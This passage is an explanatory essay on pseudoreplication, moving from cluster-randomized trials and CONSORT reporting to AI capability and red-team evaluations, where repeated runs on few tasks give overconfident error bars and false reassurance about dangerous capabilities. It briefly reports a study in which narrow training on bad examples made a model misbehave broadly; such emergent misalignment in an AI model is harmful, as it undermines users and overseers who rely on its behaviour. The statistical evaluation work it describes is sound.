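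This is why a correct analysis can't make up for poor planning. Researchers have had many sample size formulas available. *A review of methodology for sample size calculations in cluster randomised trials* had identified 57 papers on the subject before its search was complete, with adjustments for unequal clusters, dropouts and other complications. Yet the audits found that researchers allowed for clustering much less often in planning than in analysis.

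One obstacle is that researchers have to guess the ICC before they have any data. In the NIHR trials, half of the published ICCs lay between 0.001 and 0.06. With 50 patients per practice, the researchers in the example would need about 530 patients at the lower value and about 2,000 at the higher. Researchers can guess better if the ICCs from earlier trials of similar treatments were published. Earlier reviews found published ICCs for only 4% to 8% of trials, and Ivers and colleagues later found them for 18%. In the NIHR trials, researchers published the ICC for 58% of the main outcomes.

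### The CONSORT checklist

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), first published in 1996, is a checklist of what researchers should include when they publish a trial. In 2004 its developers published an extension for cluster-randomized trials that changed 15 of the 22 items, and they updated the extension in 2012. Under the extension, researchers should identify the trial as cluster-randomized in the title, explain why they randomized groups, and show how they allowed for clustering in the sample size and the analysis. They should also report how many clusters they randomized, how many they lost, and the intracluster correlation coefficient (ICC) they observed.

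The *CONSORT 2025 statement* updated the main checklist again. ECRIN's guide for clinical researchers, also titled *CONSORT 2025 statement*, lists the cluster extension among those to use with it. Trials in which each cluster receives both treatments in turn now have their own version. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* explains that a single ICC may not be enough for these trials, because patients treated at about the same time may be more alike than patients treated further apart in time.

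The extension improved researchers' reporting more than their methods. Ivers and colleagues compared trials from before and after 2004 on 14 reporting items. Five improved significantly, including whether researchers called the trial cluster-randomized in the title or abstract and whether they gave the number of clusters. The average share of items reported rose from 60% to 66%. Researchers did not become significantly more likely to allow for clustering in the sample size or the analysis. The review could have missed a small improvement, since it had an 80% chance of detecting a trend only if the share of trials allowing for clustering rose by about 20 percentage points.

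Few researchers may have known about the extension. Ivers and colleagues cite a survey of 165 high-impact journals, only 3% of which mentioned it in their instructions to authors. A reporting checklist also has a limited effect on trial design, because researchers who first open it when they write up their results have already recruited their clusters.

Diaz-Ordaz and colleagues rated how strongly each journal endorsed CONSORT and found no association with the quality of the trials. However, trials with a statistician or epidemiologist as an author more often allowed for clustering, both in planning (35%, compared with 9% of other trials) and in analysis (80%, compared with 59%). This doesn't prove that the statisticians caused the difference, because better-funded teams may be more likely both to hire a statistician and to run a good trial. But unlike a journal editor, a statistician who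 joins at the start can change the number of clusters.

The 95% in the NIHR trials fits the same explanation, because applicants for large public grants usually have to defend their plans to referees before they recruit anyone.

### Where the errors persist

Even when a trial's analysis allows for clusters, it can be unclear which question the trial answers. Bi and colleagues found that none of the 73 trials stated its *estimand*, an exact description of the treatment effect that the researchers want to measure. In 63% of the trials, the reviewers couldn't work out whether the researchers wanted the effect on the average patient or on the average cluster. The *CRT-Estimands Framework* (2026) now lists the points that researchers should specify.

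Researchers also repeat old mistakes when they adopt new designs. *Systematic review finds major deficiencies in sample size methodology and reporting* examined trials in which groups switch to the new treatment at different times, and found weaknesses in both the sample size calculations and their reporting. Its purpose was partly to catch poor habits before they became common.

Neuroscientists and cell biologists began to discuss the error widely only decades after ecologists did, though Bland had already urged statisticians in 2004 to look at studies that treat several measurements of one tissue as independent. Laboratories often take many measurements from one animal because measuring another 40 neurons in a mouse's brain is far easier than raising and treating another mouse. Suppose a researcher gives a drug to five mice, leaves five untreated and measures 40 neurons in each. If the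 ICC is 0.3, the 400 neurons provide as much information as about 31 independent ones. Even if the drug had no effect, a t test that treated the neurons as independent would find one nearly 60% of the time. In cell biology, the equivalent mistake is to divide one culture among many dishes and count the dishes as replicates. Growing a fresh culture for each dish helps, but if all the cultures descend from one patient's cells, the results still come from only one patient.

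## Does running an AI model many times on one task repeat the error?

An evaluator who runs a model 100 times on each of 10 tasks has the same kind of data as a neuroscientist who measures 40 neurons in each of 10 mice. Like taking 20 jars of water from each pond, repeating the runs is good practice. It shows how reliably the model does each task. The evaluator repeats the ecologists' error if she treats all 1,000 runs as independent samples when calculating an error bar for a claim about tasks she didn't test.

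### Tasks as places in a lake

The parts of a capability test correspond to those of the ecological and medical studies as follows.

| | Leaf bags in a lake | Trial that randomizes practices | AI capability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single measurement | A bag of leaves | A patient | An attempt |
| Experimental unit | A place on the depth line | A medical practice | A task |
| Inference space | The whole depth line | All practices that might use the treatment | The task domain |
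| What measurements in one unit share | Water temperature, a stream flowing in | Neighbourhood, doctor | The skills the task needs, its wording, its scoring rule |

Running a model many times on each task is closer to Hurlbert's leaf-bag example than to his herbicide or fox experiments. An evaluator testing one model assigns no treatments, so his advice on controls and interspersion doesn't apply. She wants to know the model's average success rate across a domain, as the ecologist wanted to know how fast leaves rot along the whole one-metre depth contour. Running the model 100 times on each of her 10 tasks is like placing 100 bags at each of 10 points on that contour.

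The ecologist could pick points at random because the whole line was available to measure. Nobody has a list of every company network that a model might attack, so evaluators can't sample those networks at random. Miller's formula assumes random draws, but test-makers collect the tasks they can get. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, used the 100 newest free problems on LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. They acknowledge that these are all the problems from one period, not a random draw, so the sampling theory is an idealization. If evaluators choose tasks that are easy to build or score, even an error bar based on the differences between tasks won't account for the resulting bias.

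### Independent attempts at a fixed task

The parallel is weakest at the level of single measurements, because attempts at a task need not affect each other, which is rarely true of measurements in ecology and medicine. Mice in one field, for example, eat the same food, catch each other's diseases and compete for the same burrows. If the evaluator keeps the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the prompt and the rest of the set-up fixed, every attempt starts from the same state, with no memory of the others, so 100 attempts at one task are like 100 tosses of one biased coin. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that people can't completely forget their earlier thoughts and doctors can't undo a treatment to try it again, but a language model can answer the same question afresh any number of times.

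The set-up may not stay fixed. A company that sells access to a model might store an answer and serve it again, or change its software halfway through a test. Zhou and colleagues looked for signs of this in five runs of each problem. The pass rates for the five runs, averaged over 14 models, were between 59.5% and 60.3%. Pairs of runs with neighbouring numbers agreed no more often than other pairs. But these checks couldn't detect a stored answer served all five times, or a gradual change over the hours that a batch of requests took.

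In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) put 25,282 questions to a small Llama model at temperature zero. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and at zero the model should always give the same answer. When they ran the same command again, 1.3% of the answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Of these, 163 got worse and 168 got better, so the average score barely moved. With different chips or serving software, 2.4% to 2.8% of the answers changed.

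*Benchmarks as Random Variables*, by Buran and Čadek, reports that repeated evaluations often vary more than coin tosses would, especially for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. They fitted a statistical model in which success depends on an agent's ability and a task's difficulty, and it fitted much better when they allowed for extra variation. This variation could mean that attempts at one task influence each other or are affected by the same chance event. It could also mean that particular tasks are unusually hard for some agents, which is compatible with independent attempts. In either case, they conclude that standard methods substantially understate the uncertainty.

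### Why the attempts are still correlated

Even perfectly independent tosses of one coin are poor evidence about a whole drawer of coins. Let *p* be the model's chance of success at a task drawn at random from the domain, and let *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ be the results of two attempts at that task, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the evaluator knew *p*, the result of one attempt would tell her nothing more about the other. Since she doesn't know it, she has to count the variation in *p* as well. The covariance of the two results is

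Cov(*Y*₁, *Y*₂) = (average covariance for a known *p*) + Var(*p*) = 0 + Var(*p*).

The law of total variance splits the variance of a single result in the same way:

Var(*Y*) = Var(*p*) + average of *p*(1 − *p*).

The first part is the variance between tasks, and the second is the variance between attempts at the same task. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation between two attempts at one task:

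Var(*p*) / [Var(*p*) + average of *p*(1 − *p*)].

When tasks are the clusters, the intracluster correlation coefficient (ICC) is zero only if the model has the same chance of success at every task in the domain.

Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time on 30% of the tasks in a domain and never on the rest. Its chance of success on a randomly drawn task is 27%. If it succeeds on the first attempt, the task must be one it can do, so its chance on a second attempt is 90%. If it fails, its chance on a second attempt drops to about 4%. The first result helps predict the second because it is evidence of which kind of task the evaluator drew, just as one of Hurlbert's two fish was evidence about the pond they shared.

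### Ten tasks with a hundred attempts each

Suppose an evaluator draws 10 tasks from such a domain and runs the model 100 times on each. The model solves three of the tasks 90% of the time and never solves the other seven. That makes 270 successes in 1,000 attempts, or 27%. There are three ways to calculate the standard error of this figure.

| Calculation | Standard error | Claim it fits |
|---|---|---|
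| Variation between attempts at the same task | 0.5 points | The model's average success rate on these 10 tasks |
| All 1,000 attempts pooled | 1.4 points | Neither |
| Variation between the 10 task averages | 13.7 points | The model's success rate across the domain |

The pooled standard error is √(0.27 × 0.73/1,000), or 1.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 30%. The evaluator has only ten task success rates from which to estimate performance across the domain, three of 0.9 and seven of 0. Their standard deviation is 0.435, and dividing by √10 gives a standard error of 13.7 percentage points, nearly ten times the pooled one.

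Ten tasks are too few, and their results too lopsided, for the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors to be reliable, so it's more sensible to count the tasks the model can do. It can do three of the ten, which gives an exact 95% interval of 7% to 65% for the share of tasks in the domain that it can do. If it succeeds 90% of the time on the tasks it can do, its overall success rate could be anywhere from 6% to 59%.

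The 990 attempts made after the first attempt at each of the 10 tasks hardly reduce the standard error, which would have been about 14.7 points with one attempt per task. The pooled figure of 1.4 points would be right if the evaluator had made one attempt at each of 1,000 tasks.

If she only wants to know about these 10 tasks, the attempts are genuine replicates. Some claims are about particular tasks, and Wang gives the examples of a driving test with published questions and an important unsolved problem such as P versus NP. For such a claim, the pooled standard error is too large because it includes the variation between easy and hard tasks, which adds no uncertainty when the list of tasks is fixed. Only the three tasks with mixed results add uncertainty. Each has a standard error of 3 points, so the standard error of the average across all ten is about 0.5 points.

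### Measured ICCs

Researchers began publishing ICCs for AI tasks in 2025 and 2026. The last column of the table uses the design effect to convert each ICC into an effective sample size for 1,000 measurements spread over 10 units.

| Type of task | Tasks × attempts at each | ICC | Effective sample size of 1,000 attempts at 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work by agents | 40 × 30 | 0.48 | 21 |
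| Mathematics problems | 105 × 3 | 0.48 to 0.86 (mean 0.68) | 12 to 21 |
| Programming problems | 99 × 5 | 0.59 to 0.95 (median 0.74) | 11 to 17 |
| For comparison: patients in 10 medical practices | – | 0.01 to 0.05 | 168 to 503 |

Even the lowest ICC for AI tasks in the table is nearly ten times the highest one for medical practices. The AI values are all higher than the 1/3 implied by Miller's assumption that difficulty is evenly spread, so repeated attempts usually help less than the table in the first section suggested. By the NIH rule of thumb, attempts at one of these tasks add little after the first one or two, while patients in a practice add little only after the first 20.

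The office figure comes from *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on simulated email, calendar, document and chat services. The pilot ran one of Google's smaller models 30 times on each of 40 tasks. With an ICC of 0.48, those 1,200 attempts provide about as much information as 80 independent ones. The main experiment ran each agent five times on each of 44 tasks. If the ICC was the same, those 220 attempts provide about as much information as 75 independent ones, almost as much as the pilot.

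Li and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals with a *cluster bootstrap*. They computed a success rate for each task, randomly drew the same number of tasks with replacement, and averaged the rates of the tasks drawn. They did this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 63% of its attempts at the 20 tasks that measured success, with an interval of 42% to 82%. Treating its 100 or so attempts as independent would have given an interval of about 54% to 72%.

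The ICCs are high because models tend to either pass a task on most attempts or never pass it. Opus passed 22 of the 44 tasks in at least 60% of attempts, 16 in none, and only six at rates in between. Zhou and colleagues found that, on average, models got the same result in all five runs on 80% of the programming problems.

Zhou and colleagues also compared the three kinds of interval from the worked example on real results. GPT-4.1 solved 59.6% of their 99 problems (they dropped one for missing data). The pooled 95% interval was 8.6 points wide, compared with 18.2 points for the interval for new problems of the same kind and 4.1 points for the interval for these 99 problems. Across 14 models, the pooled interval was typically half as wide as it should have been for new problems and twice as wide for the fixed set. In simulations based on three of the models, a pooled "95%" interval contained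 the true success rate across all problems only 60% to 72% of the time.

They define the *variance ceiling* as the variance of the score with one run per problem divided by its variance with unlimited runs. It equals 1/ICC and is the largest factor by which repetition can reduce the variance. For the median model it was 1.34, so unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14%. In the mathematics study, *Do Repetitions Matter?* (Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) found that going from one run to three reduced the standard error by about 5%. The variance formula with that study's mean ICC would predict 11%, which is also a small gain for three times as many runs.

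These ICCs can vary with the model and set-up, and Li and colleagues measured theirs on only one of each. The value also depends on the mix of tasks, as in NIST's comparison of table problems and logic puzzles. A benchmark with many tasks of middling difficulty would have a lower ICC than one where most tasks are either very easy or nearly impossible.

How much repeated runs agree also depends on temperature. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3, and a higher one would probably have made the runs less alike. Setting the temperature to zero makes the runs agree perfectly, but Miller shows that this can move the randomness into the variance between questions, which repetition can't reduce. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12. At temperature zero, the model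 always gives its more likely answer, so each chance becomes either 0 or 100% and the variance between questions rises to 1/4.

### Significance from identical copies

Kübler and colleagues use a limiting case to show that counting attempts as independent is wrong when a claim extends beyond the tasks tested. Suppose two models answer the same questions, and model A alone is right on 12 of them while model B alone is right on eight. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any question on which they differ. A would then win 12 or more of the 20 about 25% of the time, so this result is not good evidence that A is better.

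Suppose the evaluator reruns the test at temperature zero and each model gives the same answers as before. She has learned nothing new, but a significance test that counts every run as separate evidence gives a smaller P value with each rerun.

| Identical runs | Wins for A and B | P value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 and 8 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 60 and 40 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 120 and 80 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 1,200 and 800 | below 10⁻¹⁸ |

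With enough copies of the same results, any difference between the models becomes statistically significant, however small. Counting more squares in the two halves of Hurlbert's beetle field had the same effect. Real attempts usually vary, so they inflate significance less, but for the same reason.

To correct this, Kübler and colleagues average each model's results on a question over all the runs. They then randomly swap the two models' averages on each question, repeat this many times, and count how often the gap between the models is at least as large as the observed one. In the example, averaging 100 identical runs gives the same results as one run, so the P value stays at about 0.25. This matters in practice because test-makers often rerun their smallest benchmarks the most. Kübler and colleagues note that one well-known index ran a set of 30 mathematics problems ten times, which produces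 300 answers to 30 questions.

### Comparing two models

Repeated attempts help much more when the evaluator wants to know which of two models is better. If both models attempt the same tasks, a hard task lowers both scores, so its difficulty largely cancels out of the difference, just as the healthy suburb's advantage does in a trial that randomizes individual patients. The remaining variation between tasks comes from tasks that suit one model better than the other.

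Wang measured the randomness in models' answers on 500 mathematics problems, with 1,000 answers from each model to each problem. In comparisons between pairs of models, this randomness typically contributed about twice as large a standard error as the choice of problems. The ratio was about six when Wang compared versions of a model from training runs that began at the same point. Averaging over many attempts removes most of the randomness. On a benchmark of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that a difference between two models with scores near 50% must be about 12 points to be statistically significant if the evaluator runs each model once and ignores the fact that both answered the same problems. If the evaluator runs each model many times and compares them problem by problem, 2 to 4 points are enough.

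Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues also found that repetition helps with rankings. They ranked models under several combinations of language and prompt, and in 10 of 12 cases a single run ordered at least one pair of models differently from the three runs combined. This probably understates the instability, since the combined ranking included that single run.

Despite these results, the argument about a single model's success rate still holds, because there is no second model to cancel out the difficulty of the tasks. Claims that a model can't do something are usually about a single model. Even in comparisons, repetition can only reduce the randomness in the answers. In an example from Wang, two models can answer only questions that leaked into their training data, and each has seen a random selection of about half the questions on a 100-question test. The model that happens to have seen a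 few more will score higher on every rerun, even though it is no better on new questions.

### Tasks that belong together

Miller (2024) warned early on that people who test language models should not pool repeated answers. Corll (2026), in *Amplify, Don't Create*, uses the ecologists' term, warning against pseudo-replication in tests of AI agents, where evaluators wrongly count several runs on essentially the same task as independent evidence. Researchers who study a model's behaviour rather than its abilities must also decide whether to pool repeated answers. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in general. The main comparisons used 50 answers to each of eight standard questions, along with fewer answers to each of a wider set. Nadaf treats the question as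 the unit, so the 400 answers to the standard questions count as eight clusters.

Even the task may be too small a unit of analysis. Some reading benchmarks ask many questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get several of them wrong. DROP, for example, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Miller found that the standard error of an Anthropic model's score on DROP was three times as large when he accounted for questions sharing a passage. Accounting for such grouping nearly doubled the standard error on a benchmark of school mathematics problems, each translated into several languages, but raised it by only about a tenth on RACE-H, another reading benchmark.

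Agent tasks can be related in less obvious ways. Ten hacking tasks may all depend on the same type of software flaw, and a model that knows how to exploit it will solve all ten. In the mathematics study by Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues, the models solved about 89% of the algebra problems but only 29% of the geometry problems. An evaluator who tested the models on 100 geometry problems could still have a poor estimate of their mathematical ability. Even if she calculated her error bar correctly from the differences between those problems, it would apply only to geometry.

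## What do zero successes in many attempts show?

Claims that a model can't do something often rest on tests with no successes, where the usual formula for the standard error fails. If a model fails all 1,000 of its attempts, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) comes to √(0 × 1/1,000) = 0, which wrongly implies that the success rate is known exactly. A model that succeeds once in 2,000 attempts on average would still fail 1,000 in a row about 61% of the time.

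### The highest rate that fits the failures

She can instead work out how high the true success rate could be before so many failures in a row would be surprising. If each of *n* independent attempts has a chance *p* of success, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. She looks for the value of *p* at which this chance falls to the conventional 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

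This is the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive it for small medical studies in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. For example, the cancer drug cisplatin permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. Suppose researchers give seven patients an extra drug that might protect their hearing, and none of them suffers hearing loss. The upper limit at 90% confidence is 1 − 0.10^(1/7), or 28%. The researchers can conclude that the true rate is below 31%, but it could still be one in four.

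When *n* is large, the limit is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of the rule when some were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without an accident can rule out an accident rate above about 3%, but not a rate of 2%. Drug companies use the same rule to set an upper limit on the rate of side effects that never appeared in their trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

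### Ten tasks or a thousand attempts

Suppose an evaluator runs a model 100 times on each of 10 tasks and every attempt fails. If she counts attempts, *n* is 1,000 and the upper limit is 0.3%. If she counts tasks, *n* is 10 and the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%.

The 0.3% is a valid upper limit on the model's average success rate on these 10 tasks. If her claim is about the domain she drew them from, only the 26% limit is valid. Even if the model could solve 26% of the domain's tasks every time, a random sample of 10 tasks would include none of them about 5% of the time.

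Suppose the model reliably solves one in five tasks in the domain and never solves the others. The chance that it can't solve any of 10 random tasks is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. When that happens, the evaluator sees 1,000 failures. If she treats the attempts as independent, she reports with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 0.3%, although the true rate is 20%.

She could have spread the same 1,000 attempts over more tasks.

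| Tasks × attempts at each | Upper limit, counting attempts | Upper limit, counting tasks | Chance of missing a skill that solves one task in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 100 | 0.3% | 26% | 11% |
| 20 × 50 | 0.3% | 14% | 1.2% |
| 50 × 20 | 0.3% | 5.8% | 0.001% |
| 100 × 10 | 0.3% | 3.0% | 1 in 5 billion |
| 1,000 × 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% | practically zero |

She still learns something from repeated attempts at a task. If the model solves a task 3% of the time, a single attempt will fail 97% of the time, but 100 attempts will all fail only about 5% of the time. So after 100 failures she can be fairly sure that the model almost never solves that task.

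Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) faced the same choice of unit with real data in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*. They studied software that grades patches, the code that AI agents write to fix bugs. They tested whether cutting the grader off from the internet would make it reject patches it had previously accepted. It rejected none of the 281 accepted patches they regraded. However, the restriction changed nothing for 222 of them, so those could not have revealed a problem. Only the other 59 patches, written for 25 tasks, tested the restriction.

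Counting all 281 patches as independent trials would have given an upper limit of 1.1% on the rejection rate. Counting only the 59 patches gives a limit of 4.95%. When Ding and colleagues counted tasks instead, they found that up to 11.3% of tasks could have a rejection. They wanted to know whether the rejection rate reached 3%, and ruling that out would have taken 99 independent patches without a rejection. They concluded that seeing no rejections did not show the restriction to be safe.

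*SpecLook* (2026), which describes a way to speed up models that answer questions about pictures, also uses the stricter count. Its test sets contain several questions about each picture, so it uses the number of pictures to calculate the 1.63% upper limit on the error rate when no errors were observed.

### All-zero results and the ICC

When a test contains some successes, the evaluator can estimate the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) from how strongly they cluster by task. When every attempt fails, there is no variation between or within tasks, so the formula for the ICC gives zero divided by zero. The model might have the same tiny chance of success at every task, which would make the attempts independent, or it might solve some tasks easily and the evaluator happened to draw none of them. The evaluator therefore has to get the ICC from elsewhere, such as a stronger model's results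 on the same tasks.

Knowing the ICC isn't enough to calculate the chance of seeing no successes. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) shows this with two hypothetical models, both with an average success rate of 10% and an ICC of 0.1. The first model's chance of success varies smoothly from task to task, and no task is impossible for it. The second succeeds 19% of the time on just over half of the tasks and never on the others. The chance of seeing no success in 100 attempts at one random task is about 10% for the first model and 47% for the second. Converting the 100 attempts into an effective sample size of about nine gives 38%, which is wrong for both. The ICC describes how similar two attempts at the same task are, but the chance of a long run of failures depends on how many tasks are nearly or completely impossible.

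The next table shows how much this matters for the test with 1,000 failures. It uses an ICC of 0.48, the lowest value for AI tasks in the previous section.

| What the evaluator assumes | Upper limit on the average success rate across the domain |
|---|---|
| All attempts are independent | 0.3% |
| ICC of 0.48, with chances of success that vary smoothly between tasks (a beta distribution) | 5.4% |
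| ICC of 0.48, converted to an effective sample size of 21 | 13.5% |
| ICC of 0.48, with some tasks impossible and the same chance of success at all the others | 14.4% |
| Only that the tasks are independent random draws | 25.9% |

Every row uses the same data, so an evaluator who reports 5.4% is relying mostly on her assumption about how the chances vary. The 25.9% figure does not depend on any such assumption.

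*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* also proves that no finite number of failures can show that a model's chance of success is exactly zero. Suppose the model had a 1 in 100,000 chance of solving each "impossible" task on each attempt. A hundred attempts at one of them would produce a success at most 0.1% of the time, but with unlimited attempts the model would eventually solve them all.

### False reassurance

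In ecology and medicine, researchers who counted subsamples as replicates usually found effects that didn't exist, as with the useless herbicide and the beetles. An evaluator who makes the same mistake with an all-zero result is falsely reassured. If she ran the model 10,000 times on each of the same 10 tasks and it failed every time, the limit by attempts would fall to 0.003%, but the limit by tasks would stay at 26%.

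Small samples also have different consequences in clinical trials and capability tests. A trial with too few clinics will probably find no significant effect, so the researchers can't claim much. A capability test with too few tasks will probably find no capability, which is the result a developer hopes for before releasing a model. If the model can solve one task in five, it will fail every task in a three-task test 51% of the time. Requiring an upper limit calculated by task removes the advantage of a small test, since the limit after zero successes on three tasks is 63%.

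An apparent effect from a badly analysed experiment may disappear when another team repeats the work. If a test misses a capability, people may discover that capability only when somebody uses the model for a task the test did not include.

### What one success shows, and what failures leave open

A single success refutes the claim that a model cannot do something, just as a single exception refutes Oksanen's prediction about all grasslands. The evaluator only has to check that the success was real, for example that the model did not find the answer online. Failures are much harder to interpret, because they are evidence only about the tasks she sampled and the test set-up she used.

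Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, repeatedly sampled one model's answers to a single prompt and looked for harmful ones. They found none at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. The 0.7 run's upper limit on the rate of harmful answers was correct, but only for that prompt and temperature.

Nazeri and colleagues also suggest an alternative to sampling. A language model writes an answer one word or part of a word at a time and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. The researchers search for the continuations most likely to be harmful and add up the probabilities of the harmful answers they find. The total can't exceed the true probability of a harmful answer, so they can prove that a model sometimes produces harmful answers even when ordinary sampling would almost never find one.

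A failure can also be a mistake by the grader. In a separate set of cases, Ding and colleagues graded patches offline, with only the software packages that the official solution used. The grader rejected 6 of 15 accepted patches, and all six passed once it had the packages they used. Ding and colleagues had picked tasks where they expected this problem, so the cases show that it happens but not how often. An evaluator who used such a grader in an inability test might record a failure when the model had succeeded.

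### Unseen snakes and healthy herds

Ecologists have a similar problem when they look for a species and don't find it, because it may still be there. *Inferring the absence of a species* (2002) uses a five-year study of three European snake species to calculate how many unsuccessful visits would justify treating a species as absent. If a visitor has a probability *d* of seeing the snake when it is present, the chance of missing it on *n* visits is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. With *d* = 10%, it takes 29 visits to bring this below 5%.

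The calculation works only if the ecologist knows *d*, which depends on the habitat, the season, the observer, the number of snakes and the survey method. *When Is a Species Declining?* reports that three to four visits are enough for a 95% chance of detecting any of Britain's four widespread reptiles if surveyors combine walks along set routes with artificial covers for the animals to hide under. By the same formula, this implies that *d* is between 53% and 63% per visit.

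When an ecologist searches a hillside and sees no snakes, the chance that they are there depends partly on how common they are. If the search had a 95% chance of finding any snakes present, and snakes live on half of all similar hillsides, the chance that they are there is about 5%. If they live on nine hillsides out of ten, it is 31%. Similarly, 1,000 failures should reassure an evaluator less if the model's predecessor came close to solving the tasks.

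This makes the starting assumption, or *prior*, important when every observation is zero. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) point out that different priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting advice. After 10 failed tasks, for instance, two common ones give upper limits of 24% and 17% on the success rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback advise researchers to state what they already know and use it in the prior. The limit then depends on a judgement that other people may dispute, so an evaluator should show how it changes under different priors.

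Repeated visits to one hillside provide no evidence about other hillsides. Vets often have to claim that a whole country's cattle are free of a disease. According to the guide to epiR, a software package for epidemiologists, nobody can truly demonstrate this without testing every animal with a perfect test. Vets therefore choose a *design prevalence*, a level of infection that the survey should be able to detect. *Scientific report on the analysis of the 2‐year compulsory intensified monitoring*, about a brain disease of sheep and goats, explains that if 10% or more of the animals are infected, a survey with a design prevalence of 10% has at least a 95% chance of finding a case. If it finds none, up to 10% could still be infected.

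Infected animals tend to be in the same herds, so vets sample herds first and then animals within each herd. *Preparation for a potential outbreak of bluetongue virus in Ireland* calculates how many cattle to test in the zone around a first case. The planners wanted to detect the virus if it had reached 5% of herds and infected 30% of the cattle in each of those herds.

They first worked out how many animals to test per herd. If 30% of a herd is infected, the chance of missing the infection is 0.7⁸, or 5.8%, with eight animals and 4.0% with nine, so they needed nine. To find the number of herds, they could assume that testing an infected herd reveals the infection 95% of the time. A random herd then has a 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75% chance of producing a positive test, and the chance that all *n* herds test negative, (1 − 0.0475)ⁿ, first falls below 5% at *n* = 62. They therefore needed 62 herds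 with nine animals each, or 558 animals. If they had tested 56 animals in each of 10 herds instead, they would have had a 60% chance of choosing no infected herd.

An evaluator can use the same arithmetic with tasks in place of herds and attempts in place of animals. To detect a model that solves 5% of tasks at least 30% of the time, she would need 62 tasks with nine attempts each. That is 558 attempts, little more than half the number in the test of 10 tasks.

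The two stages also show why a single figure for all the animals can mislead. *Chronic wasting disease (CWD) in cervids* recommends testing for this fatal brain disease in up to 100 randomly selected areas per country, with 30 deer or related animals from each. It gives a design prevalence of 3% for areas, 10% for animals within an area, and 0.1% for the whole population. The 0.1% comes from applying the rule of three to 3,000 animals, which treats them as independent. But if the disease were present in only 1% of areas and had infected 10% of the animals there, the overall prevalence would also be 0.1%, and the survey would have only a 62% chance of finding a case.

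### What a clean record can certify

Several papers published in 2026 apply this reasoning to AI. Solving the formula for *n* gives the number of independent trials without a success needed to rule out a given rate. Ruling out 5% takes 59 trials, 1% takes 299 and 0.1% takes 2,995. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses these numbers to judge red-team tests, in which people try to make a model produce harmful answers. If a model refuses all 520 requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, which rules out 1%. But a model that gives a harmful answer 0.1% of the time would still have a 59% chance of refusing all 520.

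A single failure increases the number of runs needed to certify a low failure rate. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on software that learns to control simulated robots, calculates that certifying a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 runs if none fails and 77 if one does.

Kaur also asks how much finding no harmful answers should change someone's mind. The table compares two hypotheses, that the model gives harmful answers at a certain rate and that it does so at half that rate, and shows how much each result on 520 requests changes the odds between them.

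| Higher and lower rate | No harmful answers | One harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 14 times towards the lower rate | 6.8 times towards the lower rate |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 3.7 times towards the lower rate | 1.8 times towards the lower rate |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 times towards the lower rate | 1.5 times towards the higher rate |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 times towards the lower rate | 1.95 times towards the higher rate |

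Kaur argues from such figures that a clean record is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer when the harm is common, and weaker when it is rare. The first claim is less striking than it sounds, because in the top two rows one harmful answer is also evidence for the lower rate, since a model with the higher rate would probably have given several. The second claim matters more for dangerous capabilities, because a clean record on 520 requests provides almost no evidence about a harm that occurs once in 10,000 answers.

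Kaur proves two theorems about this. For a given limit on the number of trials and a given factor by which a clean record should change the odds, there is a harm rate above which a test within that limit can provide that much evidence and below which none can. With 100,000 trials and a factor of two, that rate is about 1.4 harmful answers per 100,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger is rarer than this. If one is, evaluators would need a method that draws out the harm more often, or another kind of evidence.

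Both theorems assume that the trials are approximately independent, and pseudoreplication violates that assumption. Test-makers often write many prompts from one template. With 25 prompts per template and an ICC of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 299 prompts would be equivalent to far fewer than 299 independent trials. Kaur shows that any positive ICC makes a clean record more likely at a given harm rate. When an expert tries 100 prompts in a row and adapts each to the model's last answer, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial requires starting again from the beginning, with a different expert or a fresh random start.

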